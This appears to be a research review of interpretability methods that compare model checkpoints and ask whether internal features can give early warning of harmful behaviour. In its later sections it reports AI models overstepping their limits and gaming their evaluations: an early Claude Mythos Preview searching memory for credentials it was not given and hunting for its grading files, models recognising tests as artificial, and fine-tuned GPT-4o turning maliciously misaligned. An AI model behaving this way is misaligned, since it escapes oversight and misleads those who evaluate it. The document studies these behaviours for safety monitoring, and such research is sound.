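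All these measures are poor at detecting small changes. If an activation has length 10 and a new feature adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.995. If the feature fires on only one token in a thousand, the average over all tokens barely changes. A hidden response to a rare trigger would be practically undetectable unless the test text contained the trigger.

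### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes the weights instead of the activations. It measures how freely the weights near a checkpoint can vary without raising the loss much. A low value means there are many nearly equivalent settings, which researchers interpret as a simpler model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it through the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero:

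```
V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)
```

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a second geometric quantity that matters less. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the allowed weights lie between −√ε and √ε, a volume of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter around its minimum and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the allowed range 100-fold for w² but only 10-fold for w⁴.

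Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a model with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the checkpoint's weights and take many small steps that combine the gradient with random noise, while an extra term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is:

```
estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)
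```

The factor nβ also controls how strongly sampling is biased toward weights with low loss. If nβ is 30 and the sampled weights have an average loss 2 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 60.

The definition assumes a local minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of pretraining usually isn't. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training as long as the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough. Estimates from different checkpoints are therefore easiest to compare when the sampling settings are the same.

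They applied the method to a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. They looked for plateaus in the LLC curve and used them to divide training into five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use token positions |
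| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The sequence resembles the one Ge and colleagues found in Pythia, and other training seeds gave similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues got the descriptions in the last column from separate measurements, not from the LLC. They designed each measurement for an ability they already suspected, and found none that explained LM5. They say that a change detected through the LLC still has to be interpreted, and they expect only large changes to produce a visible plateau.

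According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have mostly matched LLC changes to known events once training was finished, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

Other aggregate measures have been applied to larger models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses a compression-based measure and reports that Pythia-6.9B's representations were still expanding late in training, which it attributes to the model's small amount of training data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters but leaves out checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original runs appear to have become unstable. If the instability was real, a crosscoder comparing Pythia's middle and final checkpoints may find some differences that come from a fault in the run rather than from learning.

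### Labels from the geometry of the loss

Recent refinements let aggregate measures show some of what changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) estimates the local learning coefficient separately for each attention head and for different kinds of text. It uses these estimates to follow heads as they take on different roles, and it identifies a previously unknown circuit for multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps.

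A related quantity, called a susceptibility, gives finer labels. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calculate one for each attention head and each token y in a context x:

```
susceptibility = −Cov(φ(w), loss on y after x − average loss)
```

The method samples many slightly altered copies of the weights w, as in LLC estimation. For each copy, it records a quantity φ that depends on one head, along with how well the model predicts y. The covariance between the two gives each token one number per head. The model probably predicts tokens with similar lists of numbers for similar reasons.

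Gordon and colleagues did this for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and sorted them into 510 interpretable clusters. One contains the exponent 2 in formulas, another "True" and "False", and a third commas in lists of email addresses. Half the clusters matched a feature from SAEs trained on the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Much like crosscoder features, these clusters need someone to look at the tokens and name the pattern. They could simplify comparisons over training, because a cluster is a list of tokens and a researcher could check whether the same tokens cluster together at an earlier checkpoint without matching two dictionaries. This check would miss clusters that existed only at the earlier checkpoint. A cluster also doesn't come with a direction in activation space that a researcher could remove to test its effect on behaviour.

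*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities in a small model whose training goes through the same five stages, but the cause of the fifth stage has still not been identified. For checkpoints of billion-parameter models, crosscoders are still the better-tested source of labels.

### Subject–verb agreement, seen three ways

The change in Pythia-1B between 128 million and 4 billion tokens is useful for comparing the methods, because Bayazit and colleagues found it with two simple signals before training a crosscoder. They measured the model's accuracy on 3,577 agreement examples from BLiMP. For every pair of checkpoints, they also calculated the average cosine similarity of the layer-8 activations on those examples.

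Accuracy rose steeply over this stretch, and the activations changed markedly. Bayazit and colleagues added a checkpoint at 1 billion tokens because the accuracy curve had a smaller bend there, before the model could handle distracting clauses.

These two signals show when the model changed on this task, but not why. Because Bayazit and colleagues used cosine similarity, the activation signal can't distinguish new features from a rotation of old ones. CKA on the same activations would have helped separate the two. The accuracy curve does rule out a harmless rotation as the only change.

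The crosscoders supplied candidates for what had changed. Each pairwise comparison listed 18 latents with large effects on the verb:

| Checkpoints compared | Mainly earlier | Shared | Mainly later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128M and 1B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1B and 4B | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The labels shift from word endings towards classes of noun, but it is hard to tell from them when the model learned regular plurals. In the comparison of 1 and 4 billion tokens, latent 12677 detects regular plural nouns for groups of people and affects the verb only at the earlier checkpoint. Latent 9326 detects regular plural nouns and affects the verb only at the later one. Both promote plural verbs. The model may have replaced a narrow feature with a broader one, as Bayazit and colleagues favour. Or the crosscoder may have split one feature into two latents, an error that its L1 penalty makes more likely.

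A probe could help decide whether the general plural feature is new, although Bayazit and colleagues don't report training one. A researcher could label regular plural nouns, train a probe at each checkpoint, and test it on held-out nouns. If the probe failed at 1 billion tokens and succeeded at 4 billion, the feature would probably be new. If it did equally well at both, the model already had the information at 1 billion, and the two latents would more likely reflect a split or a change in how the model uses that information.

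The probe's position also matters. In "The granddaughters of every customer", the verb comes right after "customer", so the model needs the information that "granddaughters" is plural at that word. A probe for the subject's number at "customer" would show when in training the model began to carry this information there. This could explain why accuracy rose later on sentences with distractors than on simple ones.

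The probe for plural nouns would probably succeed at 1 billion tokens (step 512), since He and colleagues could already read subject number in Pythia-6.9B at that step. But they used a larger model and its last layer. The result at "customer" is harder to guess.

LLC measurements don't yet cover the change in agreement, because those for Pythia in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* start at step 2,000 (4 billion tokens), when the change ends.

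### How much a crosscoder needs to know in advance

People sometimes describe crosscoders as a middle ground: they name what changed, as a probe does, but need no target, like an aggregate measure. The comparison looks like this:

| | Probe | Aggregate measure | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Labelled examples of one property | The same text at both checkpoints, or sampling around the weights | Unlabelled text, a layer and a set of checkpoints |
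| What it returns | An accuracy for each checkpoint | Usually one number per checkpoint or pair | Thousands of latents, each with a strength at every checkpoint |
| What it misses | Anything nobody thought to label | Small or rare changes | Features that get no latent |
| When it misleads | The labels track something else, or the model ignores the property | A rotation looks like a loss, or a gain leaves the score unchanged | One feature appears as several latents |

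The description is accurate for training, since the crosscoder's loss has no term for plural nouns or any other target. It is less accurate for how Bayazit and colleagues used the method. They chose which checkpoints to compare using the two signals, both of which came from agreement sentences. They then used the same task to choose which latents to examine, ranking them by their effect on the verb. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

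For OLMo-1B, the same procedure selected no checkpoint between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. If an unrelated ability, such as matching brackets in code, formed at 500 billion tokens, the crosscoder could at best show that it formed in that gap.

The method doesn't require a task. Ge and colleagues chose their checkpoints without reference to one and labelled a random sample of 100 latents. Their approach is closer to discovery, but a sample of that size can easily leave out the important latents.

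The training text also affects which features a dictionary can learn. Smith and colleagues first used SAEs trained only on pretraining text, then fine-tuned them on chat data. The fine-tuning closed about half the gap between SAE probes and linear probes on harmful requests. It used no labels, but they had to know that the relevant features would occur in conversations. For an unknown behaviour, a researcher might not know which text to add.

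Even when a task narrows the search, a crosscoder can find features that researchers would not have thought to probe for. BLOOM's latents for verb agreement included a multilingual one for the concept of a boss, which fired on "boss", "chefe" and "jefe". But Bayazit and colleagues suspect that this latent ranked highly only because the word is common in their test sentences, so it may not matter for grammar.

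Researchers can reduce this dependence by using the methods in a different order. They could calculate CKA between neighbouring checkpoints on a broad mixture of text, with separate curves for code, conversation and each language, and train a crosscoder wherever one of the curves changes. They could then train a probe for each interesting label and test it on words and sentences that the crosscoder never saw. This last step takes little compute and would catch some wrong labels and some features that only appear to be new. Researchers would still miss features too rare to move any of the curves, so it would also be worth training a few crosscoders at regularly spaced checkpoints.

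## Evidence that feature comparisons reveal harmful behaviour

Comparing features before and after fine-tuning has helped explain harmful behaviour that researchers already knew about. In a few cases, a feature also responded when the main behavioural test detected nothing. None of the cases below shows a comparison finding harmful behaviour before behavioural tests did. Most used an ordinary SAE instead of a crosscoder, and all concern training after pretraining.

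### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced more misaligned models by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one area, such as health or car maintenance, then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. When a user asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

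They trained one SAE with 2.1 million latents on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the chat model before and after this extra fine-tuning. For each latent i, they calculated:

```
Δᵢ = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before
```

They ranked the latents by Δᵢ, averaged over nine misaligned models, and tested the top 1,000 by steering the model with each one's decoder vector. Ten latents stood out, and the strongest, latent 10, which they call the toxic persona latent, fires on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its vector to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

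Much of the selection happened in the steering step. Latents are numbered in order of Δᵢ, and the toxic persona latent is number 10, so nine latents rose more but had less control over the behaviour. Only four of the final ten were in the top 100 by Δᵢ, and the last was number 573.

When Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data instead of on the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. This is the most encouraging result for discovery, because a reviewer could have read those 100 labels without knowing what had gone wrong. But the steering step measured a known behaviour, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well an unsupervised version would work.

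They also mixed good and bad training examples. The toxic persona latent rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score became positive at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent therefore responded to a smaller share of bad data than the score did, but each mixture produced a separate model, so this doesn't show that the latent would respond earlier in a single training run. Asking the models trained on 5% bad examples more questions might also have exposed some misbehaviour.

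A second model, trained on examples of cheating at programming tasks, also scored 0% on the main test while the toxic persona latent became more active. Other behavioural tests did detect changes. For example, the model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering with the toxic persona latent didn't reproduce that behaviour, but steering with a deception latent did. An alarm based on the toxic persona latent would have correctly signalled a problem but misled people about its nature.

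The latent's activation hardly rose in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, even though some of these models became both incoherent and malicious. Wang and colleagues think this behaviour is a different effect, but the result still shows that a feature chosen to detect one kind of misbehaviour can miss another.

They describe their case as relatively straightforward because the behaviour was known and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was short enough for one SAE to fit both models. They suggest crosscoders for longer training. Sleeper-agent tests and the ten altered models in *Delta-Crosscoder* were similarly easy, since the researchers knew what behaviour they had planted.

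Later work adds controls. Some latents rise only because the fine-tuning data is about medicine or cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes comparing a misaligned model with a second model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same area, so changes caused by the subject matter cancel out. The method takes the 200 latents with the largest increases in each area, but people still select the final ones by hand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses directions extracted before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares them with random directions. This tests whether the persona existed beforehand, which a comparison that starts from a misaligned model can't do.

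### System cards that compare checkpoints

Post-training turns a pretrained base model into an assistant. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports an unsupervised comparison of an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. Anthropic trained an SAE on one checkpoint, confirmed that it reconstructed the activations of others about as well, and ranked features by how much their activation grew on several sets of prompts.

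Some of the prompts were tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. On these, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. One feature, for "fake or suspicious content", ranked first on two of the four test sets and third and fifth on the other two. The top ten also included features for word fragments and for the colons after field names in data files, so a reviewer had to decide which features mattered.

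Anthropic interprets the growth as evidence that the model increasingly recognised tests as artificial. But one set of tests closely resembled scenarios used in training, so on that set the feature may partly reflect familiarity with those scenarios or a general alertness to fraud.

To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions. Four came from the comparison, six were other SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without steering, the model took no harmful actions in 100 scenarios and said it was being tested in more than 80 of them. Steering away from some directions raised the rate of harmful actions to at most 8% or 9%, while steering away from ten random features produced no harmful actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of about 11% without steering.

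In separate automated audits, steering away from the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than steering with random features did. In one scenario, the model trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use", which it had refused to do before.

The comparison therefore found a feature that affects behaviour in a commercial model where nobody had planted anything. The model also wrote more often that it was being tested, and Anthropic doesn't show that the feature grew first and could have served as an early warning. The features did provide a way to estimate how the model would behave if it didn't treat the situation as a test.

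Similar comparisons for later models were less conclusive. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that features for storytelling grew on tests of blackmail and sabotage. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic calls the significance unclear. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found no particularly concerning patterns. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content grew across many tests, yet Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on spiritual behaviour. These results don't conflict, because the feature grew between checkpoints of one model, while the scores compare two models. Still, growth in a feature doesn't necessarily mean more of the behaviour it is named after.

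The card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the strongest evidence of this problem. Anthropic found it difficult to trace changes in cheating and reckless actions over post-training to particular features. There was no clear correlation between how much a feature had grown and how strongly steering it affected behaviour. The effects of individual features also often changed during training.

Even at one checkpoint, a feature's effect could depend on its strength. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model more likely to stop and refuse. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model did the task by ordinary means without considering the risky method. A rise in such a feature could therefore mean more recklessness or more caution.

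### Base and chat models, and simpler baselines

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B without looking for a particular behaviour. Besides the latents described earlier, their BatchTopK crosscoder learned several refusal latents, each sensitive to different reasons for refusing. This shows that a crosscoder can recover safety-related changes that researchers didn't plant. But developers train chat models to refuse, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a harmful change that nobody intended.

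Minder's team later tried simpler methods on the same models, including an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. They repeated their test of next-token predictions, adding the SAE's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations. This closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% of the gap, so the crosscoder had missed about as much useful information as it captured.

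They also tried the approach that worked on GPT-4o, looking for base-model SAE latents that were more active in the chat model, and found nothing interpretable. Their SAE was smaller, they didn't filter latents by steering, and chat training changes a model more than a few thousand examples of bad advice do. Any of these differences could explain the failure.

Anthropic used an even simpler baseline for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that needs no dictionary. The method exaggerates the difference between two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities:

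```
amplified logit = later + α × (later − earlier)
```

If a token's logit rises from 1 in the earlier model to 2 in the later one, the amplified logit is 3 when α is 1. Text generated from the amplified logits mentioned being tested more often, and frequently earlier. In one example, the amplified model identified a scenario as a test when Sonnet 4.5 itself had not. This baseline showed the same trend as the SAE. It would also work between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, even if their feature directions had changed, but it can only reveal changes that affect the model's output.

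| Comparison | Was the behaviour known? | Was it planted? | Did an intervention confirm the features' role? | Did features respond first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through bad training data | Yes, in both directions | At a lower share of bad data than the main test, in separate models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partly, from what the model said | No | Yes, with random controls | Not shown |
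| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | No specific target | No | Not reported for the listed features | No clear harmful change to detect |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | No | Some features had effects, but these didn't explain the change over training | No |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | No | No | Yes, for the chat model's predictions as a whole | No harmful behaviour tested |

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

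Ge et al. and Bayazit et al. tracked grammar, copying and similar abilities in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but neither team tracked dangerous knowledge, deception or awareness of being tested. The comparisons in Anthropic's cards mostly cover post-training checkpoints, though some of the work on Mythos Preview uses the base model as a reference.

Feature comparisons are easier in fine-tuning because most of the model stays the same. When Anthropic compared the early and final checkpoints of Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary documents, feature activations barely changed, so changes on the test prompts were easier to notice. Such changes are harder to notice early in pretraining, when most features are still forming or changing direction. Late pretraining is probably more like fine-tuning in this respect.

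Choosing prompts is also harder for pretraining checkpoints. The GPT-4o and Claude comparisons used questions and scenarios that brought out the harmful behaviour. An early checkpoint can't follow a scenario about blackmail, so researchers would have to rely on ordinary documents, which may activate a deception feature whenever a character in a novel lies.

A harmless reference model would also take more compute to produce in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because it requires a second full run without the suspect text rather than training on a few thousand examples. For Pythia-160M, the second run would take roughly 1,800 GPU hours at the speed estimated earlier. That is feasible for a small experiment, but repeating a frontier model's pretraining is not.

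A harmful feature also means something different when it appears during pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then amplifies one of the malicious ones. If so, nearly every model trained on fiction and internet forums will acquire a toxic persona feature. Detecting the feature as it forms would then correctly identify it but would do little to predict how the finished assistant would behave.

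Features for dangerous knowledge seem a better target. If a model begins to represent the steps for growing a dangerous virus, that matters regardless of which persona it later adopts.

Some evidence suggests that harmful tendencies can be present before post-training. Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview misbehaved, cut them just before the bad action, and had the base model continue them. The base model often misbehaved too. Cheating and overeager actions were more common in the final model, while destructive actions and concealment were somewhat less common. But the final model wrote the text leading up to each action, and that text may have pushed the base model towards misbehaving. The experiment supports checking pretrained models for such behaviour, though it doesn't show when in pretraining the tendencies formed.

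### What an early warning would have to show

An alarm during pretraining would need a correct label, a feature that affects the relevant ability, enough lead time to act and a tolerable rate of false alarms. Researchers have measured parts of this, mostly in separate experiments:

| Requirement | Closest evidence from fine-tuning | Closest evidence from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Labels for persona features, based on passages and steering | Hand labels for grammar latents, with many left blank |
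| Causal relevance | Steering GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ablating latents on grammar tasks |
| Lead time | The toxic persona latent rose at 5% bad data, in separate models | Probes read subject number at step 512, when the model still chose verbs at chance |
| False alarms | The toxic persona latent separated all the aligned and misaligned models in one comparison | No rate measured for harmful features in the two crosscoder studies |

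The probe result for subject number is the clearest case where an internal measurement showed an ability more clearly than behaviour did at the same checkpoint. But He and colleagues already knew what to look for, and the ability was harmless. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists as future work tracking internal measures and behaviour together throughout fine-tuning, with harmless controls.

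Lead time is the amount of training between the first alarm and the first checkpoint that passes a test of the ability. If a feature crosses its threshold at step 40,000 of a Pythia run and the model passes the test at step 45,000, the lead time is about 10.5 billion tokens, minus the tokens the model trains on while someone fits the dictionary and labels the feature.

A fair test of whether a dictionary can raise an alarm during training needs one trained only on checkpoints up to the date of the alarm. Ge and colleagues trained theirs on all 32 checkpoints at once, so activations from the end of training helped determine which latents it learned and when they fired. That is fine for studying a finished run, but it would make an alarm look earlier than anyone could have raised it.

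The behavioural test must also be sound. A pretraining checkpoint may fail only because the question is in an unfamiliar format, so researchers should give it worked examples or a little fine-tuning before concluding that it lacks the ability. In finished assistants, awareness of being tested can also distort the comparison. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on behaviour has so far been modest. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always mention it when it suspects a test.

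False alarms are the least studied of the four. The toxic persona latent separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but Wang and colleagues had selected it using some of those models. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires fixing a threshold in advance and testing it on new models. Even if 20 harmless runs produced no alarms, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. During the post-training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception and flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. If 50 such features were independent, about 39% of harmless transcripts would trigger at least one. Anthropic used Claude to remove groups of transcripts that had triggered a feature for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception,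 and people reviewed the most worrying transcripts. The system caught real problems, including the model searching for the files used to grade it. However, the published examples are case studies, so they don't show how often the system raises false alarms.

A small experiment could test all four requirements together. One team could train 20 models the size of Pythia-160M, adding documents about an invented dangerous procedure to the training data of 10 of them. A second team would receive the checkpoints in order, without being told which models had the extra documents or what the documents described. It would train crosscoders on the checkpoints received so far and record each alarm with its label before seeing any test results. It would then ablate the flagged latents and measure whether the model became worse at the procedure. The 20 training runs would take roughly 36,000 GPU hours.
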